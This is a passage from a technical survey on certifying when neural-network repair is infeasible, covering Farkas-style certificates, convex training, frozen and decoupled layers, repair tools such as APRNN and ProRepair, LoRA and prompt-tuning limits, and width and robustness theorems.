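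The earlier network has output |θx − 1|, which must be at least 0.5 for all x from 0 to 1. Here θ can lie anywhere between 3 and 10. The input x = 0.14 is a counterexample for θ = 7. It also rules out every other θ from about 3.57 to 10, which leaves the interval from 3 to about 3.57. The input x = 0.3 rules out that whole interval, so the answer is "unsat".

The record of such a run is an infeasibility certificate. It lists boxes that cover the parameter set and gives, for each box, an input at which every parameter setting in the box violates the property. A checker can confirm each entry by bounding the network's output for that input over the box, without relying on the search that produced it.

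The search for counterexamples is numerical, so its solver can return an input that violates the property only within the solver's tolerance and therefore removes no weights. If this happened repeatedly, the procedure would keep halving boxes and could end with a false "δ-sat". Kong and colleagues prevent this by requiring each counterexample to violate the property by a margin ε, which is larger than the search's tolerance but smaller than δ. They prove that the procedure then always stops with a correct answer.

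The number of boxes limits this method. Halving the range of each weight once creates 2^p boxes for p weights, or about 4.2 million for a network with 22 weights. Kong and colleagues report much smaller experiments. Finding a Lyapunov function with three coefficients took 44 seconds for a pendulum and 27 seconds for another system, both with δ = 0.05. Every reported run ended with a solution, so these times do not indicate how long an "unsat" answer would take.

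### Convex versions of training

Some training problems have an exact convex version even though every weight is free. Pilanci and Ergen study networks with one hidden layer of m ReLUs, trained on n examples to minimise

½ · (total squared error) + (β/2) · (sum of all squared weights), with β > 0.

Each hidden ReLU is on for some examples and off for the others. The convex program has two linear models for each on/off pattern that can occur, one for positive outgoing weights and one for negative. Linear constraints keep each model consistent with its pattern, and a penalty on the models' sizes replaces the penalty on the weights.

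Pilanci and Ergen prove that the convex program and the original problem have the same minimum if m is at least m\*, the number of non-zero linear models in an optimal solution. m\* is at most n + 1. In a case with one-dimensional inputs, *Effects of width-dependent model hyperparameters and ℓ2-regularization on the loss landscape* (2026) derives a threshold of at most four. Other researchers have extended the approach to certain deeper networks, convolutional networks and transformers, but *Convex Optimization of Spiking Neural Networks with Global and Approximation Guarantees* (2026) describes these results, too, as covering overparameterised networks, which have ample width.

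For narrower networks, the convex minimum is still a lower bound, so it can prove infeasibility. Suppose each of the n outputs may differ from its target by at most τ and the squared weights may add up to at most S. Any acceptable network then has an objective of at most ½nτ² + ½βS. If the convex minimum is higher for some β, no acceptable network of any width exists. The proof can consist of one multiplier per example, much like a Farkas certificate, but checking it means considering every activation pattern.

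Such a proof cannot show that a network is too narrow, because the bound is the same for every width. If a wide network meets the error and weight limits, the bound cannot exclude a narrow one. In the running example, two hidden ReLUs can meet the constraints, so if S is large enough for that solution, the convex program cannot be used to prove that one ReLU is too few. Its infeasibility proofs therefore depend on contradictory data or on the weight limit.

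The number of patterns is also a problem. Three examples and one input plus a constant give the six patterns in the earlier proof, but 1,000 examples and five inputs plus a constant can give more than 16 trillion. *A Recovery Guarantee for Sparse Neural Networks* (2025) points out that assuming most weights are zero greatly reduces this number, but a proof that used this assumption would cover only sparse networks.

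The usual remedy is to sample some of the patterns. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) relies on a result that the sampled program has the same optimum as the full program under mild conditions. This works well for training, but leaving out patterns can only raise the minimum, so the sampled value is not automatically a lower bound on the full program's minimum. A certificate would also have to establish that the omitted patterns cannot lower the minimum. It is often easier to prove that a network is too narrow for its specification by using a theorem about what networks of that width can compute, as a later section does.

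## What frozen layers rule out

Engineers often freeze part of a network during repair, because changing fewer weights takes less computation and risks less of the network's existing behaviour. Freezing also makes infeasibility easier to prove. If the frozen layers come first, the output can depend on the input only through the features those layers compute.

### When two inputs have the same features

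If the frozen layers produce identical features for two inputs, the network gives both inputs the same output, whatever the later weights are. Repair is therefore infeasible when the two inputs must have different outputs, and adding more layers after the frozen ones does not change this.

In the running example, if the frozen part is a single unit, max(0, x − 0.9), it outputs zero for every x up to 0.9, so the inputs 0 and 0.5 collide. The network's output must be at most 0.1 at input 0 and at least 0.5 at input 0.5, so the two inputs together are an infeasibility certificate. It can be checked by computing the features of both inputs and comparing the outputs that the requirements allow.

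Collisions can occur where the frozen layers discard information. If a layer has fewer units than inputs, the input can move in some direction without changing any of the layer's weighted sums. ReLU layers discard more, because a unit that is off outputs zero however negative its weighted sum is. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and 50 units in its first layer, but in a region where only three of those units are on, two-dimensional sets of inputs share the same features. A verifier can search for collisions by running two copies of the frozen layers and looking for a pair of inputs with equal features and incompatible requirements. The weights in both copies are fixed, so this is an ordinary verification problem with twice as many inputs.

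Repair can also be infeasible when two inputs have features that are close but not identical, if the later layers' weights are bounded. If the features are δ apart and the outputs must differ by at least m, the later layers must have a Lipschitz constant of at least m/δ. Suppose the frozen part of the running example outputs 0.01x. The features of 0 and 0.5 are then 0.005 apart, and the outputs must differ by at least 0.4, so the later layers must have a Lipschitz constant of at least 80. Unbounded weights can achieve this, but repair is infeasible if the only later layer is a single output weight of size at most 5. With several later layers, the product of the norms of their weight matrices is an upper limit on the Lipschitz constant, since a ReLU never increases distances.

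### When the features differ but a linear layer is not enough

Now let the frozen units be max(0, x) and max(0, x + 0.5). Different inputs between 0 and 1 give different features, because the first feature is x itself. But both units are active throughout this interval, so every weighted sum of them is a straight line, and by the earlier Farkas proof, no straight line satisfies the property.

The same conflict appears in the features. The input x = 0.5 has features (0.5, 1), the average of the endpoints' features, (0, 0.5) and (1, 1.5). A linear last layer must therefore give x = 0.5 the average of the two endpoint outputs, which is at most 0.1. A linear layer fails whenever an average of features from inputs that need low outputs equals an average of features from inputs that need high outputs, as in Kirchberger's theorem. Unlike in a true collision, the features still contain all the information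 about x, so adding a hidden layer after the frozen one could resolve the conflict.

The frozen units max(0, x) and max(0, x − 0.9) do allow a solution. With output weights w₁ and w₂ and a constant b, three of the requirements are:

- b ≤ 0.1, from the limit at x = 0;
- 0.4w₁ + b ≥ 0.5, from the safety property at x = 0.4;
- w₁ + 0.1w₂ + b ≤ 0.1, from the limit at x = 1.

Since b is at most 0.1, the second requirement makes w₁ at least 1. A larger b makes it easier to bring the output back down at x = 1, but even with b = 0.1 and w₁ = 1, the third requirement becomes 0.1w₂ ≤ −1, so w₂ must be −10 or lower. Setting w₁ = 1, w₂ = −10 and b = 0.1 meets every requirement. If the weights may be at most 5 in absolute value, the problem is infeasible. Multiplying the three requirements by 1.5, 2.5 and 1, and w₂ ≥ −5 by 0.1, then combining them gives the contradiction 0 ≤ −0.5.

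The weight has to be so large because the second unit has only the last tenth of the interval to bring the output down. If it switched on at a point c between 0.6 and 1, w₂ would have to be −1/(1 − c) or lower, so a limit of 5 is enough only for c up to 0.8.

Comparing pairs of inputs does not reveal this problem, so the last layer may still be unable to meet requirements that pass the pairwise test. No pair of requirements in the example needs a Lipschitz constant above 1, and a nonlinear function of the features could meet them all with that constant. A linear layer needs a weight of 10 because it has to use the same weights at every input.

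### Decoupled networks

Repairing an inner layer is harder because changing its weights can switch units on or off in that layer and all later layers. Finding suitable weights for even one such layer is NP-hard. Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid this difficulty by changing the kind of network.

In a ReLU network, each weight affects both which units are on and what values they pass on. A decoupled network separates these effects with two copies of the original network. The activation channel keeps the original weights and determines which units are on for each input. The value channel computes the output. Each of its units is on exactly when its counterpart in the activation channel is on, even if its own weighted sum is negative. Before repair, the two copies have the same weights, so the decoupled network computes the same function as the original. Repair changes one layer of the value channel.

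For any given input, the pattern of active units is now fixed, so the output depends linearly on the weight changes Δ in the chosen layer:

N′(x) = N(x) + J(x)Δ.

J(x) contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to that layer's weights. This formula is exact for weight changes of any size in a decoupled network, but only an approximation for small changes in an ordinary one.

Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate this with a network that has one input and three hidden ReLUs. It outputs −0.5 at x = 0.5 and −1 at x = 1.5, and the specification requires an output between −1 and −0.8 at the first point and between −0.2 and 0 at the second. After changes to the first layer, the outputs are

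−0.5 − 0.5Δ₂ and −1 − 1.5Δ₂ + 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄.

A linear program finds the smallest sufficient change, Δ₂ = 0.6 and Δ₃ ≈ 1.13, with the other weights unchanged.

The same method works for properties on whole regions if the activations are piecewise linear. Changes to the value channel do not move the pieces on which the network is linear, so the repaired network satisfies the property on a piece if it satisfies it at the corners. The program includes each shared corner once per piece, because the repaired function may jump where pieces meet.

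Theorem 5.4 shows that, for a finite list of inputs, the procedure either returns the smallest change to the chosen layer that satisfies the specification or reports failure. If it reports failure, no decoupled change to that layer satisfies the specification. Theorem 6.4 shows the same for properties on polytopes. Both results apply only to the chosen layer and this kind of network.

### What a decoupled proof means for the ordinary network

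A version of the running example shows why the proof does not carry over in general. The network

y(x) = max(0, x + 0.1) − max(0, x + 0.2)

outputs −0.1 for every x from 0 to 1, so it meets the accuracy constraints and violates the safety property. Suppose repair may change only the hidden layer. In the ordinary network, replacing x + 0.2 with 2x − 1 solves the problem: the output rises from 0.1 at x = 0 to 0.6 at x = 0.5 and falls back to 0.1 at x = 1. But this repair works by switching the second unit off for the first half of the interval. In the decoupled network, both units stay on throughout, the output remains a straight line, and the linear program correctly reports that no decoupled repair exists.

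Conversely, a decoupled network can sometimes satisfy a specification that no ReLU network can, such as the earlier example with two touching regions, which requires a sudden jump at x = 0.5. The decoupled network can make this jump if one of its units switches on at 0.5, because the value channel can output 1 as soon as the unit is on.

For ReLU networks, if no decoupled repair of a layer exists, then any ordinary repair of that layer alone must switch at least one unit on or off at some input in the specification. Otherwise, a decoupled network with the same new weights would produce the same outputs and so satisfy the specification, which has been ruled out. Repairing this layer alone therefore requires a method that can change activation patterns.

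The proof carries over to the ordinary network in one case, when the repaired layer is the last one and has no activation after it. Changing that layer's weights cannot switch any unit, so the decoupled and ordinary networks compute the same function. A failure therefore proves that no change to the last layer of the ordinary network works.

### Two experiments with proofs of failure

Sotoudeh and Thakur tested their method on SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 weights, which they reduced to nine classes. The specification consisted of photographs that image classifiers often get wrong, and SqueezeNet classified only 18.6% of them correctly. They tried to repair each of ten layers separately. With 100, 200 or 400 photographs, the method repaired every layer. With all 752, it repaired seven layers, ran out of time on one and proved that the other two had no decoupled repair.

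Fine-tuning, which retrains the network by gradient descent on the new examples, adjusted all the weights together and fitted every photograph in each of the four experiments. The architecture can therefore classify all 752 photographs correctly, and the two negative results come from freezing the other layers and fixing the activation patterns. However, fine-tuning was slower and lowered accuracy on ordinary test images by 13 to 15 percentage points, compared with 5.3 for the best single-layer repair.

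The other experiment used the ACAS Xu network N2,9 and a property called φ8, which allows either of two pieces of advice in certain encounters. Sotoudeh and Thakur required the network to satisfy φ8 on ten two-dimensional slices of the input space. Instead of allowing either piece of advice, they required the repaired network to give, at each corner, whichever of the two scored higher in the original. The program had a solution for the last layer but for none of the other six.

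Most of those six layers have 2,550 weights, ten times as many as the last layer, so the number of free weights is a poor predictor of feasibility. The six proofs apply only to repairs that follow the fixed rule.

Fine-tuning failed on this problem, even though the last-layer repair shows that a solution exists. It made 1,000 passes over the data and took more than an hour, compared with 21 seconds for the linear program. The number of sampled points at which the network violated the requirement rose from 3 to 181.

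### Repair that keeps the architecture

Some users cannot deploy a decoupled network because it is not an ordinary network with new weights. *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) presents APRNN, a tool that returns an ordinary network with the original architecture. Like the decoupled method, APRNN uses linear programs, but it obtains linearity by adding constraints.

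For each region in the specification, APRNN picks a reference point and records which units are active at that point. It then requires every unit to keep the same state at all corners of the region. Under these constraints, the output is linear in the weights of one layer together with the biases of that layer and all later ones. APRNN can repeat the process at several depths, so it may change many layers.

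Every solution of the final program is a valid repair, but a failure doesn't prove that no repair exists, because the constraints on the units also exclude some valid repairs. Tao and colleagues therefore define a negative answer to mean that the network could not be repaired "with the given arguments", which include the choice of layers. The result also depends on the choice of reference points.

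In one small example, the choice of reference point determines whether APRNN finds a repair. A network with one input outputs 0.5 everywhere between x = 2 and x = 4. The specification requires at most 0.4 at x = 2.5, at least 0.5 at x = 3 and at most 0.5 at x = 3.5. If all three points stay on the same linear piece, the output at 3 is the average of the other two, which is at most 0.45 and so below the required 0.5. The decoupled method therefore fails on every layer. APRNN also fails if it uses the three points themselves as reference points. If it uses 1.5 as the reference point for 2.5, one unit changes state between the points and APRNN finds a repair. A third tool, REASSURE, which adds small patch networks to the original, does not detect the conflict in this example and returns a network that violates the specification.

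Tao and colleagues report no infeasible cases in their own experiments. After they had divided the input space of N2,9 into 27,600 small regions, APRNN took 102 seconds to repair the network for five safety properties over the entire space. In later tests by Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), described in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects*, APRNN succeeded on 8 of 36 ACAS Xu networks with the property φ2. Their own tool, ProRepair, repaired all 36 without changing the architecture, so a repair exists for each of the 28 networks on which APRNN failed.

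Ma and colleagues found further failures on image classifiers with backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden pattern, planted by an attacker, that makes the network mislabel any image containing it. The task was to make the network classify 50 such images correctly. APRNN's program had no solution in 3 of 28 cases, all of which ProRepair repaired. In another test, on 16-dimensional regions, one of 20 linear programs was infeasible and another ran out of memory. Such a region has 65,536 corners, and APRNN requires each unit to be in the same state at all of them.

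### Adjusting the features first

Ma and colleagues designed ProRepair to avoid these constraints. It instead freezes the later layers, which turn features into a classification, and changes the earlier layers, which compute the features.

For an input with a wrong output, ProRepair starts with a small box around the input's current features and computes guaranteed lower bounds on how well the frozen later layers satisfy the property throughout the box. If the bounds do not prove the whole box safe, it moves the box in the direction that should improve them and tries again. Once it has a safe box, it trains the earlier layers by gradient descent to move the input's features into the box. For properties on regions, it collects counterexamples, repairs them in this way and checks the whole region with a verifier, splitting any part that does not pass.

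The backdoor experiments suggest why changing the features can be better. On one traffic-sign classifier, all three methods corrected the 50 images, but they affected ordinary images very differently.

| Method | Accuracy on ordinary images |
|---|---|
| Before repair | 97.6% |
| Decoupled repair | 8.4% |
| APRNN | 5.4% |
| ProRepair | 96.7% |

Ma and colleagues attribute such losses to changes in the later layers, which distort the sets of features that lead to each class. Near-collisions between features are a plausible cause. If a backdoor gives an image of a stop sign almost the same features as an ordinary image of another sign, the later layers can separate the two only if their output changes sharply over a short distance in feature space. Some of these last-layer problems might well have had no solution if accuracy had been a hard constraint.

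ProRepair cannot prove infeasibility. It reports failure when it reaches its limit on attempts to find a safe box, on training steps, or on subregions (10,000), but a repair may still exist in any of these cases.

A related method adjusts the features and uses an exact step for the last layer. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) considers networks that make yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan. Two people who differ only in a protected attribute, such as gender, should get the same decision. The paper's tool, ProF, first computes an interval for each feature that covers everyone similar to a given person. It then trains the earlier layers to shrink these intervals while preserving accuracy on a small set of training data. Collisions help here, because if all these similar people had exactly the same features, any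 last layer would treat them alike.

Training rarely shrinks the intervals to zero, so ProF next uses a mixed-integer linear program to look for a last layer that gives each group a consistent decision. The program uses bounds that describe how the features vary together, because separate intervals can include combinations of features that no person has. In an example from the paper, two features can each reach 14 but never at the same time. Separate intervals give a lowest possible output of −1.8, but the true minimum is −0.6.

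This kind of overestimate would weaken any proof of infeasibility, since a last layer might fail only on combinations that never occur. A constant output always satisfies fairness, as it does φ2, so a conflict can arise only from further requirements, such as accuracy constraints or limits on the weights. On four data sets, ProF removed about 96% of the unfairness on average, compared with 71% for the best earlier method.

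### The last layer of large image classifiers

Engineers often freeze nearly all the weights in large models. Nawas, Tao and Thakur, in *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers*, change only the last layer of vision transformers, image classifiers that divide a picture into patches and process them with attention. This layer is linear, so the removal step is a linear program, whose constraints require the correct label for each image to score higher than every other label.

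With 1,000 labels, this program becomes very large, and it ran out of memory on more than 700 images. Nawas and colleagues therefore let the solver change only the weights for labels that occur among the images to be repaired. On 700 images, this reduced the time from almost eight hours to about four minutes.

If the weights are unbounded, a proof that this smaller program is infeasible also proves that the full program, which can change the whole last layer, is infeasible. Suppose some last layer classifies all the images correctly. We can keep its weights for the labels that occur, restore the original weights for all the others, and add the same large constant to the score of every label that occurs. The comparisons among these labels do not change, and a large enough constant puts their scores above those of all the other labels. So if the full program has a solution, the smaller one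 does too. The constant might ruin the network's accuracy on other images, but this does not affect whether a solution exists.

No such case occurred in their experiments. The method repaired up to 10,000 images with 20 different labels, so the frozen features contained enough information to separate them all. The table shows how much accuracy on ordinary images fell after linear programming repaired 2,000 images with four labels.

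| Network | Type | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/32 | Vision transformer | 0.01 |
| DeiT | Vision transformer | −0.01 |
| VGG19 | Convolutional | 1.03 |
| ResNet152 | Convolutional | 11.28 |

The repairs of the two convolutional networks lose too much accuracy for a user who can accept a loss of at most one point. The problem may still be feasible for that user, because the program minimised the change to the weights rather than the loss of accuracy, and another solution might preserve more accuracy. Nawas and colleagues leave the reason for the difference between architectures to future work.

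### Answers that a frozen output layer can never give

If the output layer is frozen instead, some answers may be impossible whatever the earlier layers do. A language model typically chooses among tens of thousands of tokens (words or parts of words) but has only a few thousand features. The score of token i is wᵢ · h, where h is the list of features and wᵢ is a fixed vector for that token. If wᵢ is a weighted average of other tokens' vectors, its score is the same weighted average of their scores. At least one of those tokens therefore scores at least as high, so token i can never be the sole top choice.

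Suppose there is one feature and three tokens, with weights −1, 0 and 1. The middle token always scores 0, and at least one of the others always scores 0 or more, so the middle token never beats both. Adding a constant of 0.5 to its score makes it the top choice when the feature is between −0.5 and 0.5. In general, a token can never score higher than all the others if its weight is a weighted average of theirs and its constant is no higher than the same weighted average of their constants.

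A linear program can find these averages, and their weights are a checkable certificate. If a specification requires an impossible token as the top answer, repairing the earlier layers cannot satisfy it. Impossible tokens are rare in practice. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, examined 150 public models and found impossible tokens in 13 of them. These tokens were so uncommon that they were unlikely to reduce the models' quality.

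### Low-rank changes and prompts

Low-rank adaptation freezes a model's weight matrices and adds a correction to each. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, so its rank is at most a small number r. This leaves far fewer numbers to train but also restricts the weights that training can reach.

For example, suppose a frozen layer with two inputs and two outputs returns its input x unchanged, and the specification requires −x, within some tolerance, for every input of length 1. A correction of rank 1 sends at least one input of length 1 to zero. On that input the layer still returns x, which is a distance of 2 from the required output. Repair with rank 1 is therefore infeasible for any tolerance below 2, while a correction of rank 2 can meet the specification exactly. For larger matrices, the smallest worst-case error that a correction of rank r can achieve is the (r + 1)th largest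 singular value of the difference between the required matrix and the frozen one.

In deep networks, corrections in different layers can work together. Zeng and Lee (2024), in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, show that, under a mild assumption, a fully connected network can reproduce any smaller target network if the rank is at least

(width of the frozen network) × (depth of the target) / (depth of the frozen network).

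A rank of 25 is enough for a frozen network with 12 layers of width 100 to match a target with three layers. For transformers, a rank of half the embedding size (the length of each token's vector) is enough to match any target of the same size. These thresholds are sufficient but not necessary, so a rank below them does not prove infeasibility. They are more useful for recognising when a failed repair has been mistaken for an infeasible one. If a smaller network is known to satisfy the specification and the rank is above the threshold, a solution exists and training failed to find it.

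Prompt tuning changes even less. It freezes every weight and trains only a few vectors that the model reads before the actual input. An attention layer computes weighted averages of the tokens' values, with weights that depend on how well the tokens match. The added vectors take up a share a of the total weight and reduce the weights of all the original tokens by the same factor, 1 − a. They therefore cannot change the ratio between the weights of two original tokens in that layer, a limit that Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) analyse in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*

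This can make a specification infeasible for a model that consists of one such layer. Suppose two inputs have the same match scores, which give their two tokens weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The tokens' values are 0 and 1 in input A and 1 and 0 in input B, so the outputs are 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B. With a prompt whose average value is c, they become

0.1(1 − a) + ac and 0.9(1 − a) + ac.

The output for B is still higher for every prompt, so no prompt of any length can satisfy a specification that requires a higher output for A.

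*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) proves a more general result of this kind. For a given single-layer transformer, it constructs data sets that the transformer cannot fit with a prompt of any length. It also proves that there is a sufficiently powerful transformer that can approximate any Lipschitz function on sequences through prompts alone. The limits of prompt tuning therefore depend on the frozen model, and a failed search for a prompt does not by itself show that none exists. In the two-token example, changing the weights could succeed where prompts cannot. If the match scores depend on a single coordinate of each token, a rank-1 correction can reverse their sign, which swaps the attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and gives A the higher output.

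## Limits set by width, size and smoothness

A theorem about what an architecture can compute sometimes proves a specification infeasible before the repair loop runs. The simplest case is the running example with one hidden ReLU. As x increases, wx + b only rises or only falls. The ReLU may flatten part of this line but never reverses its direction, and the output weight either keeps the direction or flips it everywhere. The output is therefore monotone in x, so y(0.5) lies between y(0) and y(1). The accuracy constraints keep both endpoints at or below 0.1, so y(0.5) cannot reach the 0.5 that the safety property requires.

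The earlier proof of this result took 12 linear programs. The monotonicity argument is shorter and rules out more architectures. A chain of monotone functions is monotone, so stacking any number of hidden layers with one unit each does not help, and neither does replacing the ReLUs with sigmoids. The argument does require each layer to receive its input only from the layer before it. If x also feeds directly into the output, one hidden ReLU is enough:

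y(x) = x + 0.1 − 2 · max(0, x − 0.5).

This output rises from 0.1 at x = 0 to 0.6 at x = 0.5 and returns to 0.1 at x = 1. *ResNet with one-neuron hidden layers is a Universal Approximator* (2018) shows that, with enough layers, such direct connections remove the limit altogether.

A theorem can certify infeasibility only if it applies to the user's own specification, as this one does. Many results about network size show only that there is some data set that no network below a certain size can fit. An engineer cannot conclude from such a result that a network is too small for the data at hand, which may be much easier to fit than the worst case.

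### Networks too narrow to enclose a region

A level set of a network contains all the inputs that give the same output, like a contour line on a map. Johnson (2018) proved in *Deep, Skinny Neural Networks are not Universal Approximators* that, for networks with two or more inputs, every connected piece of every level set extends to infinity if no hidden layer has more units than the network has inputs. With two inputs, this means no contour line can close into a loop. The result holds at any depth, for ReLUs, sigmoids and many other activations.

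Suppose an accuracy constraint requires a network with two inputs to output −1 at the origin, and a safety property requires it to output at least 1 everywhere on the unit circle. Johnson's argument shows that no ReLU network with hidden layers of at most two units can satisfy both.

1. Add units with zero weights until every hidden layer has two. Then change the weights slightly so that every hidden weight matrix is invertible, and replace the ReLU with a nearly identical function that always increases. If these changes are small enough, the output moves by less than 0.5 anywhere in the unit disc. It is then still below −0.5 at the origin and above 0.5 on the circle.
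2. No hidden layer of the new network merges two different inputs. Together, the hidden layers map the input plane continuously and one-to-one onto an open region of another plane.
3. The output is linear in the last hidden layer. The inputs with the same output as the origin therefore correspond to the part of a straight line that lies inside this open region, which consists of segments without endpoints.
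4. A contour that stayed within a bounded part of the input plane would have to have endpoints or close into a loop, and a segment without endpoints does neither. The contour through the origin therefore runs off to infinity and must cross the unit circle. At the crossing, the output would have to be both below −0.5 and above 0.5.

A single hidden layer with three units is enough. Let u₁, u₂ and u₃ be vectors of length 1 that point in directions 120 degrees apart, and let

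y(x) = 2.31 · [max(0, u₁ · x) + max(0, u₂ · x) + max(0, u₃ · x)] − 1.

At the origin, the output is −1. On the unit circle, the sum in brackets varies between 0.866 and 1, so the output is at least 2.31 × 0.866 − 1, or just over 1. Adding one unit to a layer therefore makes the property satisfiable, which adding any number of two-unit layers cannot do.

Johnson saw the same difference when training networks to separate a class around the origin from another in a ring around it. A network with six hidden layers of two units learned a boundary that almost surrounded the inner class but left a narrow channel to the outside. A network with one hidden layer of three units easily learned a closed loop.

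The theorem certifies that a specification is infeasible whenever a closed surface of inputs that need high outputs surrounds an input that needs a low one, or vice versa. A checker needs only the layer widths, the connections, the surface and the point inside it. But the proof depends on the whole surface. As Johnson notes, any function on a discrete set of points extends to one that the theorem allows, so the theorem cannot show that a finite list of counterexamples conflicts. Each time the repair loop adds a point on the circle, the contour may still pass through a gap between two other points. If the weights are bounded, the earlier compactness argument shows that some finite set of points conflicts, but the loop could take many rounds to find one.

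The ResNet paper also shows that if no hidden layer of a ReLU network is wider than the input, the region where the output is positive has either zero or infinite volume, so the network cannot give a positive output throughout a small ball and a non-positive output everywhere else. Neither result restricts the ACAS Xu networks, whose hidden layers are much wider than their input.

### Keeping a label within a given distance

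A common robustness specification, called robust memorization, requires a classifier to give the correct label to each of N data points and the same label to every input within distance μ of that point. *The Cost of Robustness* (Kim, Moon and Yun, 2025) measures its difficulty by the ratio ρ of μ to half the smallest distance between points with different labels. If ρ is above 1, the balls of radius μ around some two points with different labels overlap, so the specification contradicts itself. If ρ is 1, the balls touch, and no continuous function can give the exact labels, as in the earlier example with two touching regions. If ρ is below 1, a large enough network can always satisfy the specification.

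Kim and colleagues use a data set of d + 1 points in d dimensions to show that the first hidden layer must be wide enough. The origin has one label, and the d points with one coordinate equal to 1 and the rest 0 have the other. The smallest distance between the two classes is 1, so μ = ρ/2.

Suppose the first hidden layer has m units, with m smaller than d. Its weighted sums depend only on the part of the input that lies in the space spanned by its m weight vectors. Call this the visible part. The squared lengths of the visible parts of the d unit vectors add up to at most m, so at least one of these vectors has a visible part no longer than √(m/d). If this length is less than ρ, moving that point and the origin towards each other by less than ρ/2 each makes their visible parts equal. The two moved inputs then have the same features but need different labels. To avoid such a collision, the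 network needs

m ≥ ρ²d.

With 100 inputs and ρ = 0.5, the first layer must have at least 25 units, however large the later layers are. If it has fewer, every choice of first-layer weights produces a collision like those that frozen layers cause.

The same argument gives a test for other data. Take k pairs of points with different labels and put the differences between the points in each pair into the rows of a matrix. Every difference must have a visible part of length at least 2μ, so the squared visible lengths must add up to at least 4μ²k. But m units can make this sum no larger than the sum of the m largest squared singular values of the matrix. If

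σ₁² + … + σₘ² < 4μ²k,

the specification is infeasible for this first layer. For 1,000 pairs and μ = 0.25, for example, the m largest squared singular values must add up to at least 250. This is a certificate for the user's own data, although it detects only a first layer that is too narrow.

Yu, Gao and Zhang (2024), in *Optimal Robust Memorization with ReLU Neural Networks*, measure distance by the largest change in any coordinate. They prove that for some data set and some permitted μ, no network narrower than its input dimension can robustly memorize the data, whatever its depth. Kim and colleagues strengthen this result by showing that, under the same distance, some data set requires a first layer of at least min(N − 1, d) units whenever ρ is above 1/2. These are worst-case results, so a user needs to check whether the argument applies to their own data.

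Yu and colleagues also construct a network that works for every data set with more than nine inputs, as long as the balls do not touch. For each data point, it computes a function that equals the point's label throughout its ball, decreases outside it and is at most zero on balls with other labels. The network outputs the largest of these functions. For N points with d inputs, it has width 3d + 1, depth 2N + 1 and (N − 1)(12d + 5) + 2 non-zero weights. For 100 points with ten inputs, this is a width of 31, a depth of 201 and 12,377 non-zero weights. If an architecture contains this one and the weights are unbounded, a failed repair of such a specification must be due to the repair method. But the weights can become very large, because each function must fall to zero within the gap between two balls. If the weights are bounded, the specification may therefore be infeasible when ρ is close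 to 1.

Yu and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network with one hidden layer of two ReLUs can robustly memorize a given data set with a given μ.

### How many weights robustness takes

Without a robustness requirement, about √N weights can fit any N reasonably well separated points, and some data sets need this many, as Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir showed in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021). The table shows how many weights are enough for every data set as the robustness ratio grows, according to Kim and colleagues. It leaves out constants, logarithms and a term of order d for the connections to the inputs.

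| Robustness ratio ρ | Sufficient number of weights |
|---|---|
| Up to 1/(5N√d) | √N |
| From there to 1/(5√d) | N · d^(1/4) · ρ^(1/2), with an arbitrarily small share of each ball misclassified |
| From there to 1 | N · d² · ρ⁴ |

Very small balls therefore cost nothing extra. For larger ones, Kim and colleagues prove that some data sets require a number of weights on the order of

(ρ² · min(N, d) + 1) · d + √N · min(1/√(1 − ρ²), √d).

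The published version adds that the upper and lower bounds match, up to logarithmic factors, when the number of inputs is comparable to or larger than the number of points. Kim and colleagues leave a gap between the bounds in other cases.

How the weights are arranged across width and depth also matters. *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization* (Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2025) shows that the width must grow with the logarithm of N to keep μ fixed as the data set grows, and that this rate is enough. *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* (Yang and Yang, 2026) studies networks of width W and depth L without a robustness requirement. When the smallest distance between points shrinks no faster than a power of N, W²L² of about N is enough for suitable widths and depths. If the points can be exponentially close together, W²L must be at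 least of order N, so extra depth helps much less. These lower bounds also apply to robust memorization, because a network that gives the correct label throughout a ball around each point also gives it at the point itself.

All these counts are for the hardest data set of a given size, and most leave the constants unspecified. They help an engineer choose an architecture before seeing the data, but they can't prove that a particular repair is infeasible.

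### The law of robustness

A stricter kind of specification limits the network's Lipschitz constant, which bounds how fast the output can change anywhere. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that small networks usually cannot meet such a limit while closely fitting noisy data.

Take n data points with d inputs each and labels between −1 and 1, and a network with p weights. Let σ² be the noise level, meaning the average variance of the label once the input is known. If the network's mean squared error on the data is at most σ² − ε, then with high probability its Lipschitz constant is at least of order

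(ε/σ) · √(nd/p),

up to logarithmic factors. The theorem makes three main assumptions:

- The inputs are independent samples from a distribution that satisfies isoperimetry. This means that a function with Lipschitz constant L differs from its average by more than t with probability at most 2 · exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), for some constant c. Suitably scaled Gaussian distributions and uniform distributions on spheres have this property, and mixtures of such distributions also work.
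- The labels contain noise, so σ² is positive.
- The weights are at most polynomially large in n and d.

The proof starts with a single function and random labels of 1 and −1. To fit them, the function must be near 1 at about half the points and near −1 at the others. Isoperimetry makes at least one of these values rare, with a probability of roughly exp(−d/L²) at a random data point. The probability of fitting all n labels is then roughly exp(−nd/L²). A network with p weights can compute infinitely many functions, but each is close to one of about exp(p) functions, ignoring logarithms in the exponent. For one of these to have a reasonable chance of fitting the labels, p must be at least about nd/L².

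For example, the MNIST collection of handwritten digits has n = 60,000 and d = 784. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a network with 100,000 weights that fits random labels would have a Lipschitz constant of about 22. A Lipschitz constant of about 1 would take roughly 47 million weights.

With proven constants, the result is far weaker. Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, gives the lower bound

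(ε/512) · √(nd/(cQ)), where Q = p · ln(48WJ/ε) + ln(16/δ).

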